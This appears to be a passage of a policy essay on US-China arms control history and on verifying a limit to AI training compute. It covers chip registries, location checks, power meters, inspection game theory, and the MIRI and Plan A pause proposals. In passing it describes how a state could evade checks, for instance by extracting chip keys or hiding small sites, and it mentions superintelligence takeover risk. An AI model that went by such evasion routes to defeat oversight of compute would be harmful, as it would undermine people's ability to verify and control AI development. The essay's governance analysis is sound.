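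### When China joined

| Rule | China's position at the time | What the rule would restrict | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial test ban, 1963 | About to test its first bomb | The atmospheric tests it was planning | Never joined |
| NPT, 1968 | Already a recognised nuclear power | Its nuclear exports | Joined in 1992 |
| Complete test ban, 1996 | 45 tests and a working arsenal | Any further tests | Signed after its last test, not ratified |
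| Three-way warhead limits | Much smaller arsenal, growing fast | The growth of that arsenal | Refuses |

China's decisions on the test bans in 1963 and 1996 depended on whether it had enough tests and warheads for its own purposes. It did not wait to match the United States, which it has never done in either. This does not explain why China joined the NPT so late, since it could have joined as a nuclear power from the start. The timing of its accession fits the growing disadvantage of staying out, as China was isolated after 1989 and about to become the only one of the five recognized nuclear powers outside the treaty.

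China never signed the 1963 treaty, even after the treaty had stopped restricting it. It held its last atmospheric test in 1980 and promised in 1986 to hold no more, but it still stayed out, perhaps because by then nobody was penalizing it for doing so. The most likely explanation is that China accepts a limit when it has what it thinks it needs and refusing has begun to harm its interests. Neither condition holds for warheads today. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on only four cases. The causes are also hard to separate, because in the early 1990s the Cold War ended just as China's arsenal matured and its trade was opening up.

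### Chinese arguments about AI

Zhao sees similar caution in China's approach to AI. After China declined to sign the declaration of the 2024 Seoul summit on military AI, APLN's *Why US-China Rivalry ‘Impedes’ Global Efforts to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* quoted him as saying that Beijing was wary of commitments "that might tie its hands in the future". The declaration called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Two months after the summit, Xi affirmed that principle with Biden in Lima, so it was probably not the obstacle. China may have disliked other parts of the Seoul text, or preferred a statement it had written with one equal partner.

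In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's security research centre, writes that Western governments expect rules and transparency to build trust, whereas Chinese officials tend to want trust before they accept rules. Many in China also see American-led AI rules as an attempt to contain their country, and the Chinese and American governments both ask first whether a proposal would help the other side.

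The nuclear record fits this only in part. China joined the NPT while American sanctions from 1989 were still in place, and it signed the test ban six months after a military crisis with the United States over Taiwan. But Sha remembered the 1990s as a golden age for arms control because relations between the great powers had improved. Distrust of Washington did not prevent China from signing, but both treaties included many other states and were not mainly about China's rivalry with the United States. Neither would be true of a two-power limit on AI.

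Xiao still favours cooperation, and argues that it can begin without trust if it is narrow enough. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao cites Cold War hotlines as a model and recommends exchanges on safety testing, joint exercises on AI failures and ways to report incidents. In the Tsinghua CISS essays of June 2026, Sun Chenghao, another researcher at the centre, proposes that China and the United States persuade Britain, France and Russia to adopt the principle of human control over nuclear weapons. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, and thinks that distrust and the difficulty of verification rule out much openness about such systems for now. These are the Chinese voices most open to working with Washington, and none of them proposes a binding limit on how capable AI may become.

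Qi Haotian, in the same collection, expects neither country to make the first concession on military AI. Qi points out that AI could help the stronger side find and destroy the other's nuclear forces, which might push the weaker side to fire its weapons early in a crisis for fear of losing them. If Chinese planners believe this, American progress in AI gives them another reason to build more warheads and refuse a cap on them. Limiting that use of AI might make a warhead cap easier for China to accept, but the United States would be giving up an advantage, and China would need a way to verify that it had done so.

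## Checking compliance with a limit on AI training

Rivals who distrust each other can still accept a limit if each can check that the other is keeping it. For advanced AI, the compute used to train a model is probably the easiest thing to check, because a large training run needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. Suppose the United States and China agreed that nobody in either country may carry out a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations (additions or multiplications) unless the developer declares it and lets monitors watch.

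*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines almost the same rule, which would let both countries keep training larger models as long as they gave notice. This is milder than a cap, but Daley expects the country in the lead to refuse it if a small lead could become decisive, because notice mostly helps the country that is behind.

### The size of an undeclared run

An Nvidia H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in real training. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, it completes 3.1 × 10²¹ operations. A 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations would therefore take about 32,000 of these chips.

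A cheater could use fewer chips for longer or more chips for a shorter time. About 8,000 chips would be enough for a year-long run, but the other country would have four times as long to discover it and respond. Finishing in 30 days would take about 96,000 chips, which is more computing power than Huawei's Horinger site is estimated to have, and a data centre of that size is hard to hide.

Laws already use thresholds like this. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose models took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. From 2023 until its repeal in January 2025, an American executive order required reports on training runs above 10²⁶ operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that such rules rely on developers' own figures, which no government can check independently.

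Proposed treaties vary much more in the limits they set. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four that would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Reaching the lowest limit in 90 days would take about 320 chips, which would fit in a large room, while reaching the highest would take about 320,000, which would need one of the biggest data centres in the world.

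### What monitors would have to show

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) breaks the task into smaller claims that monitors would have to confirm. For the rule on 10²⁶ operations, monitors need to know how many chips exist, where they are and what they have computed, and to be confident that nobody is hiding a large site. A cheater has to defeat only one of these checks, so the system fails if any one of them does.

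| What monitors must show | Main tools | How ready they are |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips exist | Factory monitoring and a chip registry | A registry needs engineering work but no new research |
| Where the chips are | Inspectors and cameras | Ready now |
| | Remote location checks | Need engineering work |
| What the chips computed | Power meters | Ready now, but crude |
| | Re-running samples of declared work, counters inside chips | Need research |
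| That nobody is hiding a large site | Satellites, intelligence, whistleblowers | Ready now, but weak against small sites |

Most of these ratings come from Ansari, who assessed 20 hardware tools in April 2026 and found that the ones a treaty would need most were the least mature. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) also expected most tools to need years of work.

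Monitors could record every new AI chip at the factory and track it to a data centre. This is feasible because few companies can make the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese firm TSMC produces almost all advanced AI chips, three firms make high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch firm ASML makes all the most advanced lithography machines. But China is building its own supply chain, so monitors would need access to Chinese factories too.

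The chips already in use are a bigger problem. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder, but that around a million chips might stay unaccounted for. If these were as fast as an H100 and one state controlled them all, it could carry out about 30 training runs of 10²⁶ operations each simultaneously. They probably have many owners, but nobody can currently prove that.

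Inspectors can visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. They could also check a chip's approximate location remotely. A server sends the chip a random message, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. Using several servers can narrow the area further. Ansari reports an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key, because another device could then sign the replies.

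Monitors could check a known site by adding up the work they have confirmed and showing that too little chip time remains for a forbidden training run. For example, a company might have 100,000 chips at one site, most of them serving customers. Over 90 days, those chips provide 216 million chip-hours, and a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million. Monitors would therefore have to account for at least 68 percent of the site's chip time. If a cheater could spread a run across many sites, monitors would have to do the same calculation for the whole country, and the required share would be much higher.

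Monitors can confirm declared work by repeating part of it. The developer saves the model's state at intervals, and monitors re-run randomly chosen stretches to see whether they get the same result. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that does this in separate blocks, allowing for small rounding differences between machines. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, give a formula for how many checks such a system needs. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, *n* random checks will find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. About 3,000 checks would have a 95 percent chance of exposing a developer who falsified one record in a thousand, however many records there were.

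A mathematical proof that the training took place as declared would remove the need to repeat it as a check, but *OVIG* (2026), a study of how to audit training, finds that such proofs still require too much computation for routine use on large models. Repeating the training can show that the declared work was real, but not that the chips did nothing else.

Power meters might fill that gap, because every operation uses energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested this idea on Nvidia A100 chips in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*. The energy an operation uses varies so much that, in the worst case, an inspector with only power readings could not rule out as much hidden work as the machine could officially do. With additional restrictions and the ability to re-run declared work, the possible hidden share fell to about 6 percent at best. At a site with 100,000 chips, that is the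 work of about 6,000 chips, well below the 32,000 needed for a forbidden 90-day run.

A counter built into the chip would be more precise, but Ansari found no working prototype that could resist tampering. Leading chip firms might need 18 months to four years to develop one, and another four years to install it in enough data centres. A programme that started at the end of 2026 would finish between 2032 and 2034.

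Speed matters as well as accuracy. If monitors checked a site every month and needed two weeks to analyse the results, they might not discover a 90-day run until day 44, leaving 46 days to respond. Daley stresses that a system provides information but no warning if it detects a run only after someone has finished and copied the model.

Large data centres stand out from above because of their cooling equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably find sites that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips. Smaller sites are harder to identify because they use the same kind of cooling as hospitals and hotels. The 10-megawatt threshold comes from a single public analysis, in which a program found every site above that size and missed every smaller one in its sample. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a state that deliberately hid a site might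 also conceal a much larger one. Koopmanschap and Barten do not think monitors could rule out even a hidden site of 100,000 H100s with full confidence, though hiding one would be difficult.

Evidence of cheating can also come from people. Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence among the tools that need the least preparation, but they cannot say how well these would work. That would depend on how many people knew about the cheating and how loyal they were. The United States might worry more than China about this uncertainty, since an American engineer can talk to a reporter with much less risk than a Chinese one.

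### Why the threshold ages

A limit of 10²⁶ operations is useful only while dangerous models take at least that much compute to train. If better methods make training ten times more efficient, a developer can get the same result with 10²⁵ operations. A 90-day run then needs about 3,200 chips instead of 32,000, and the rule no longer requires the developer to declare it.

The treaty could lower its threshold to 10²⁵ to cover such runs again, but checking would become much harder. Satellites cannot reliably find a hidden site as small as 3,200 chips. At a known site with 100,000 chips, the 6 percent of work that might be hidden, equal to about 6,000 chips, would now be more than enough for a violation. The accountants would have to confirm 97 percent of the chip time there, up from 68 percent.

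At the tenfold yearly gain that Fist and colleagues consider possible, 320 chips would be enough for the training run after two years. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that about 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container, so a developer could fit all the chips in four containers. With faster chips, the developer would need even fewer.

Domestic regulators face pressure to raise their thresholds. The compute used for the largest training runs has roughly doubled every six months, so a fixed threshold catches a growing number of ordinary models. Ansari notes a proposal to raise the EU's threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations. A treaty that also raised its threshold would be easier to check, but it would miss more of the models that worried its signatories.

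Baker and colleagues conclude that verification could ensure that governments understand the newest capabilities and prepare defences before others acquire them, but that it probably cannot indefinitely prevent a given capability from spreading. Governments could gain more time by restricting chip production and perhaps the large experiments that lead to more efficient training. But a treaty that covered research would be much more intrusive, and the country with the better methods would be reluctant to let inspectors see them.

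A model's abilities also depend on how much computing it does when someone uses it. Many current models can spend longer on a hard question, for instance by trying several approaches and comparing the results. Suppose a model trained with 10²⁵ operations can match one trained with 10²⁶ if it does 100 times as much computing for each answer. Its developer has stayed below the threshold, but anyone who can pay for the extra computing can get the stronger model's performance. That might be worth the expense for a few important problems, such as designing a weapon or improving the next AI model.

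Monitoring this kind of computing would be difficult because it looks like ordinary commercial use. Scher and Thiergart point out that monitors would have to know about every running copy of a model. A developer can also improve an existing model with further training or build a new one by distillation, and neither method needs a very large run. One of the treaties that Koopmanschap and Barten compare therefore sets a separate, lower limit of 10²³ operations for further training. This limit covers some of the smaller runs, but monitors would have to examine many more projects.

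### How more access can destroy a deal

Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors with enough access could make up for much of the missing verification technology, so a strict agreement may be feasible soon if governments want it badly enough. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would go further by requiring chips to be switched off wherever monitors could not verify their use. Coe and Vaynman's model explains why states might refuse the access inspectors need.

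In Coe and Vaynman's model, two states divide a stream of benefits worth 1 in each period. One state, the builder, can secretly try to arm. The attempt costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ* in each period. The other state, the watcher, detects the attempt with probability *τ* and can respond with war or an arms race, either of which is costly for both. Each side values the next period at a fraction *δ* of the present one. For the limit on AI training, arming would mean an undeclared training run. The basic model lets only one side arm, but Coe and Vaynman find similar results when both can.

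A deal without inspections is possible if

*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλ*(*W* − *V*) − *k*

Here *S* is what the two sides save by avoiding conflict, *W* is the value of conflict to a builder that has already armed, and *V* is what the builder gets if the watcher catches and punishes it. The left side is the largest reward the watcher can offer for compliance, multiplied by the chance that a cheater loses it. A cheater loses the reward if the watcher detects the attempt, and also if the attempt succeeds, because the new weapon then becomes known. The right side is the expected gain from cheating minus its cost.

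As an invented example, suppose *δ* is 0.95, which makes the whole stream worth 20. Conflict would leave the watcher with 10 and the builder with 8, so 2 would be lost. A builder that had armed first could expect 16. An attempt to arm reduces the builder's payoff by 0.1 and has a 20 percent chance of success. The deal holds only if the watcher has at least a 68 percent chance of detecting an attempt in each period. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement.

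If satellites and spies would detect only 40 percent of attempts, the builder has to let inspectors in. But inspectors may also learn things that would help the watcher win a conflict. An agreement with inspections therefore has to meet a second condition, the security requirement:

1 + *δA* + *B* ≤ 1/(1 − *δ*)

*A* is what the watcher could get from conflict, using what its inspectors had learned. *B* is what the builder could get by expelling the inspectors and arming openly. The 1 is the current period's benefits, and the right side is the value of the whole stream of benefits. If *A* and *B* add up to more than that value, no division of the benefits will keep both sides in the deal. With these numbers *B* is about 9, so the deal can hold only if *A* is at most 10.5.

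| | No inspections | Full access | Filtered access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of detecting an attempt | 40% | 90% | 90% |
| Chance needed to deter cheating | 68% | 81% | 71% |
| Value of conflict to the watcher | 10 | 11 | 10.2 |
| Result | Fails, the builder would cheat | Fails, the watcher would exploit what it learned | Holds |

With full access, the watcher is very likely to catch a cheater, but it learns so much that conflict becomes too attractive. The builder expects this and refuses the deal. Full access also raises the detection rate needed for a deal to hold, because a watcher with more to gain from conflict leaves the builder a smaller share. In the last column, inspectors are just as good at catching cheaters but learn less about everything else, and the deal holds.

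Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is Coe and Vaynman's clearest example. Inspectors looking for banned weapons needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security service that hid the weapons programmes. That service also protected Saddam, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. Iraq obstructed inspections at such sites even after it had given up its banned weapons. American officials took this as evidence that Iraq still had the weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

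A country with advanced AI faces a similar but milder danger. To confirm that a training run stayed under the limit, monitors might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how heavily they are used and what software they run. Daley notes that the answers could reveal how quickly a state can mobilise compute, where its bottlenecks are and which sites work for the military. A rival could use this information to plan cyberattacks or restrict the supplies whose loss would hurt most.

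### Where AI stands among other technologies

Daley draws on work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who argue that two properties of a technology affect how severe this trade-off is. The first is distinguishability, or how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses. If the two look alike, inspectors need to look more closely. The second is integration, or how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. If it is widely used, close inspection will also reveal many other secrets.

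| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles in silos | Warships and aircraft |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear material | Cyber weapons, satellites |

Missiles in silos are the easiest weapons to check, because satellites can count the silos, which have no other use. Nuclear fuel can be used in a power station or a bomb, so inspectors need close access to nuclear plants, but that access reveals little about the rest of a country's forces. The warships limited in 1922 were so distinctive that countries could check compliance without inspectors. Satellites can be harder to check than any of these, because civilian and military ones can be difficult to tell apart and close inspection can reveal a country's other military capabilities. American and Soviet negotiators failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons, partly because a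 craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it.

AI software is hard to check because the same model may write advertisements or plan an air campaign, and companies and armies use it for thousands of tasks. A rule on training compute is easier to check because it covers a physical process. Daley places large AI data centres between missile silos and biotechnology for ease of checking. In biotechnology, the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. A building with 32,000 chips is easy to tell from an office, but a forbidden training run inside it may look much like a permitted one.

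Governments could make inspections of AI training somewhat less intrusive by deciding where the training takes place. If companies carried out their largest training runs at sites with no military work, inspectors would see fewer unrelated secrets. This would not help inspectors find secret projects elsewhere, and the commercial secrets at those sites would still be worth stealing. It would also be expensive for companies that now use the same chips for training, research and serving customers.

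### Better monitoring and better spying

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were close to agreeing on how many inspections a complete nuclear test ban would need. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some suspicious sites. Daley recounts that Nikita Khrushchev had offered three inspections a year, while Washington was asking for seven. They never settled the difference, and the Partial Test Ban Treaty did not ban underground tests.

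The gap between the Soviet offer of three inspections a year and the American offer of seven mattered more politically than technically. Suppose a country had 100 unexplained tremors a year and inspectors chose among them at random. A single secret test would have a 3 percent chance of being inspected under the Soviet offer and a 7 percent chance under the American one. Inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but neither number would have given certainty. Daley concludes that each number reflected a political judgement about how much doubt a government would accept. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording, so agreeing on five inspections might not have saved the ban.

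Daley expects the same argument over compute, with the added complication that the AI systems monitors use to find a forbidden training run can also extract secrets from harmless-looking data. A series of short compliance reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments. A rival that combined the reports with satellite images, job advertisements and records of chip deliveries might even learn when the laboratory's next model is due. A state also has to consider what a rival's future systems could learn from the data it hands over today.

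Better monitoring technology can make an agreement less likely if it raises fears of spying. A state that fears spying may provide less data, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the treaty in the rival state can then cite this uncertainty to demand closer inspection, which makes the first state more afraid of spying. In the nuclear test ban talks, opponents emphasised a real method for muffling an underground explosion, while supporters emphasised how difficult it would be to use. Scientific research could narrow this disagreement but not settle how much risk was acceptable.

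The argument is strongest for data that only a treaty would make available. Satellite images and job advertisements are available without a treaty, and both governments will use AI to analyse them either way. Better analysis of such evidence raises the chance of catching a cheater without new access. Coe and Vaynman credit improved satellites with making the 1972 limits on missile launchers possible, eight years after similar talks had failed. In their model, the effect of a new tool depends on how much it improves detection compared with how much it reveals about everything else.

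### Checks that reveal only compliance

American and Soviet negotiators once agreed on a simple device for checking compliance without exposing missile secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed that each side's inspectors could visit any missile site at any time, then realised it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. For the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, it devised a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving a factory was banned without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles. American officials knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but they judged the system good enough, and the Soviet government accepted it.

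According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, an ideal check on AI would show one country that another was following the rules while keeping both countries' most important secrets safe. Cankaya and colleagues have designed a device that comes close to this ideal. It would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world and compute a hash of all the data that passes. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The monitoring country would receive only the fingerprints, but it could later challenge the operator to submit the original data to a secure facility, which would check the data and report only whether it complied with the rules.

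Each side also has to trust the equipment. An optical splitter would send the operator a copy of everything the device sent to the monitors, so the operator could confirm that no secrets were leaving with the fingerprints. The design needs no processor that both countries trust. It would make it hard to send the results of secret work out through the cables, but it would not stop the work itself. Monitors would still have to watch the building in case someone carried the results out or installed another connection.

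Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose checking compliance at the chip itself. A small guarantee processor in a tamper-proof case would observe each AI chip and confirm that it followed agreed rules. If the United States and China could not agree on one design, each could build its own processor, and the system would lock if the two processors' outputs differed. Inspectors would also take apart one in every thousand finished devices, chosen at random. These inspections would have a 63 percent chance of catching a cheater who had tampered with 1,000 devices, a 96 percent chance with 3,200, and would be almost certain to succeed with 32,000. But stealing a powerful model might take only one compromised device, which such a sample would almost certainly miss.

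Much of this has not been built yet. Cankaya and colleagues have published a specification but not built a device. They think a small team of engineers could make a demonstration version in a few months. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version of the guarantee processor in under two years and fit it to existing chips. Nvidia's H100 already has a security feature that can run an agreed program without showing either side the other's data, but Ansari found that it did not yet cover jobs spread over many chips, which include all frontier training runs.

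Researchers have tested some parts of these checks. Besides the power measurements on A100 chips, Ansari reports that programs have identified AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic with 95 percent accuracy, but only when nobody was trying to fool them. Daley mentions a study that measured and reduced the information leaked in six small verification tasks. None of these tests shows that a check can both protect a country's secrets and catch a government determined to cheat at the scale of a real data centre.

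An international inspectorate could also see everything and report only whether each country complied. Coe and Vaynman consider this a good solution in principle. But both sides would have to trust the inspectors to keep what they saw secret, and American intelligence reportedly infiltrated the UN inspection team in Iraq. Both sides would find it easier to trust a device whose output they can examine.

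The United States and China could test such devices together before they agreed on any limit. For two decades before the 1996 nuclear test ban, an international group of scientists developed and tested methods that later became part of the treaty's monitoring system. Daley recommends a much faster version for AI, with short rounds of tests that show what each method can detect, what it leaks and how soon it gives a warning. The two countries could build a small data centre for the tests, so that neither would have to open a working one at first. Each side could try to cheat in turn, to see whether the other could catch it without learning anything else.

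## Proposals for a verified pause

Two groups have published detailed proposals for how the United States and China could agree to restrain AI together. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who think that superintelligence built with current methods could wipe out humanity, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. In July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's team of forecasters at the AI Futures Project published Plan A. MIRI's agreement would halt progress for as long as safety requires, possibly decades, while Plan A would slow it and let China catch up.

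### MIRI's draft: a halt with a low ceiling

The MIRI draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of the number used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, but could carry out smaller ones freely. They could keep serving their existing models to customers and train each model further with up to 10²³ operations.

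Outside monitored sites, nobody could link AI chips with a combined computing power greater than that of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the training speed assumed in the previous section, a cluster of that size would take about five years to complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations. But the draft cites an estimate that training becomes three times as efficient every year. At that rate, the same cluster could train an equally capable model in about ten weeks three years later.

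The draft therefore also bans research that would make general AI models more capable or would undermine the inspections. Inspectors would interview researchers, and monitored training runs could use only methods on an approved list. MIRI's researchers think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. The research ban still looks like the weakest part of the scheme, since people can develop ideas without a large data centre and a single idea can matter a great deal. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold.

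MIRI's researchers propose an agreement run by a council that would at first include only the United States and China and could act only when both agreed. In an emergency, the head of a technical body could change the training limits at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days without the council's approval. The council would also have to approve challenge inspections of suspicious sites, so either country could apparently block an inspection of itself. Unlike Baruch in 1946, the researchers give both powers a veto, because they think an agreement has to reflect who holds power.

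The United States and China would begin with confidence-building and transparency measures and work up to the full agreement. Police and intelligence agencies would trace existing chips through sales records, power consumption and whistleblowers. Inspectors would at first have constant physical access to the monitored sites, and tamper-resistant controls on the chips could later replace some of their visits. Other countries would have to join too. MIRI's researchers estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if only the United States and China paused, someone else would catch up in perhaps two years.

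Violators would face diplomatic pressure, then sanctions, and finally whatever means other governments had to disrupt the project. Because the draft lets existing chips keep running, a country that openly broke the agreement might succeed before anyone could stop it. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. MIRI's researchers considered this but chose the milder version so that people could keep using today's models.

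The MIRI paper also admits that its draft agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". In the long run it would, because American companies could no longer use their advantage in chips to train better models. At first, though, the ceiling on training would favour them. They could keep using models trained with far more than 10²⁴ operations, while Chinese developers could not lawfully train new ones on that scale. The American proposal of 1970 on multiple warheads would have had the same effect, and a Chinese negotiator could fairly say that the MIRI draft freezes the American lead in place.

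### Plan A: a shared ceiling that rises

Plan A is a scenario in which the United States makes only good choices, China pursues its own interests, and the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Kokotajlo explains the reasoning in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, describes the steps in order.

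The two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new chips by auditing the few companies that design and make them. They would then locate the chips already in use and move nearly all of them into data centres that the other side's auditors could enter. Engineers would need one or two years to develop the monitoring devices for these sites. From the early 2030s, both countries would raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities at the same pace. In the mid-2030s they would pause at systems as capable as the best human experts, and use those systems to work out how to make more powerful ones safe.

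The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. About 5 percent could be unaccounted for under Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate, so the 98.5 percent figure looks optimistic. Kokotajlo points out that smuggling makes the problem worse, because Beijing may not know where all its chips are and so could not prove that it wasn't hiding any.

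Under Plan A, developers would publish their training methods and continuous logs of what their research data centres were doing, but not customers' conversations or the models' weights. Rival companies, academics and foreign governments could all look for dangerous work. Kokotajlo expects them to notice it sooner than monthly auditors would, since a cheater would have several weeks between visits. Publication would also give the leader's methods to the follower. This is deliberate, because Plan A is meant to help companies in several countries reach the frontier.

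If countries kept building data centres during a pause, one that was a year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away in 2033, because it would have far more compute. As a safeguard, if the deal collapsed, each country could destroy the data centres that the other had built since signing. Kokotajlo suggests chips that stop working unless the rival keeps sending them a code. More crudely, the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where each could seize the other's without attacking its home territory.

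| | MIRI draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | No training above 10²⁴ operations, and a ban on research into more capable general models | A shared ceiling that rises until a pause in the mid-2030s |
| Order of steps | Transparency measures, then chip tracking and the full ban | Control of new chips, location of old ones, audited sites, joint progress, pause |
| Inspections | Access to sites, interviews with researchers | Auditors from the rival country, published research |
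| Response to cheating | Sanctions, then disruption of the project | Diplomacy, then destruction of compute built since the deal |
| American lead | Existing models stay ahead at first, but the lead loses most of its value | Disappears as others catch up |

### Whether China would sign while behind

A government that expects to catch up has little reason to accept a pause that keeps it second. MIRI argues that leaders who understood the risk would sign anyway, because a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, and that even a 10 percent chance of extinction should be enough to persuade them. MIRI concedes in its draft that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025. The draft offers China an equal seat on the council but no way to catch up.

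Plan A offers China a way to catch up, through what *Introducing Plan A* calls "an enforced tie". This should appeal to a country that is losing the race, but Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that Chinese leaders probably don't think they are losing. He thinks they expect to win in the long run and give little thought to the danger of losing control of AI, and that they will probably reject the plan as long as both are true. They might change their minds if an accident frightened them, or if they concluded that America's compute advantage would keep them behind until superintelligence arrived.

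*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, argues that a country as confident as China is unlikely to decide within a few years that it needs one of the most invasive deals in history. China trails in AI models but leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and many other industries. One of Plan A's authors replied that the argument for China wanting a deal would be significantly weaker if China did catch up, or if it failed to see that a lead of a few months could be fatal. The United States would then have more reason to want a deal.

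That reply is fair, but it leaves the two governments wanting the deal at different times. The side that expects to lose prefers a tie, so both would want one only if each expected to lose or both feared the race itself. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* makes the same objection from the American side. The concessions that would attract China, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is most likely to reject. A deal that kept a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Trump's refusal to work with China while the United States is ahead supports this view.

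Kokotajlo also guesses that the United States is less likely than China to want a deal. He supports one partly because of dangers that do not come from China, such as a company or a president using superintelligence to take control of the country. These are good reasons for Americans to want limits on their own companies, but they do not explain why the limits should help China catch up. He now thinks the plan should have begun with domestic rules, such as requiring companies to use 80 percent of their compute to serve customers and only 20 percent for research and training. Chinese developers borrow so many American ideas that such rules would probably slow them down too.

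Gan's simulations of AI pauses give some support to starting alone. In the simulations, a full race carries an 80 percent chance of global catastrophe. If the leader pauses alone for 12 months and keeps doing safety research, the chance falls to 29 percent, close to the 27 percent for a joint pause of the same length. A leader pausing alone must restart after a year or be overtaken, but a joint pause can last 24 months, which lowers the chance to 7 percent. These figures assume that the first country to complete its development ends the danger from both. Without that assumption, the risk after a 24-month joint pause is still 79 percent.

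Both governments would also want to know how they would settle disputes. In Plan A's story, a Chinese company finds a way for models to keep learning after their release. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators do not, so the two presidents bargain and threaten until they agree on a mutual ban. The critique objects that treaties are supposed to replace this kind of bargaining with rules, and that without rules, governments would hesitate to let a rival cripple their economy. Plan A replies that muddling through with full transparency would be better than the present situation. A deadlock would leave the limits in place under the MIRI draft, but under Plan A the disputed research could continue unless one side was frightened enough to destroy the other's compute.

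It would also be hard to tell when that moment had come. Radar can detect incoming nuclear missiles, but experts would probably disagree about whether a new training method was dangerous. The researcher Tom Davidson adds that a country might not punish a violation, because the other side would destroy its data centres in return. Kokotajlo accepts that carrying out the threat would do huge harm and thinks it should, so that governments would do it only to prevent something worse. The threat would therefore be most credible against an obvious bid for world domination and least credible against a project that was probably safe.

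### The time left to answer a breakout

Any pause depends on the response window, the time a country has to detect a breakout and respond before the advantage is lost. Gan calculates how this window changes during a 36-month pause between a leader and a follower six months behind.

Each country values survival at 1 and control over the future at 4. If neither country wins outright, they share control equally, so each gets 2. Development lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do.

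| Outcome for a given country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation: both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Breakout: it advances and the rival does not respond | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Race: both advance | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Waiting: the rival advances and it does not respond | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoners' dilemma, so without monitoring both countries race. Monitoring changes the odds. If it would expose a secret advance *m* times a month on average, the chance of catching the cheater within a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). A country that catches its rival in time restarts its own programme, because racing is worth 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. The cheater then gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. Complying is at least as good as cheating if

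e^(−*mw*) × (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0

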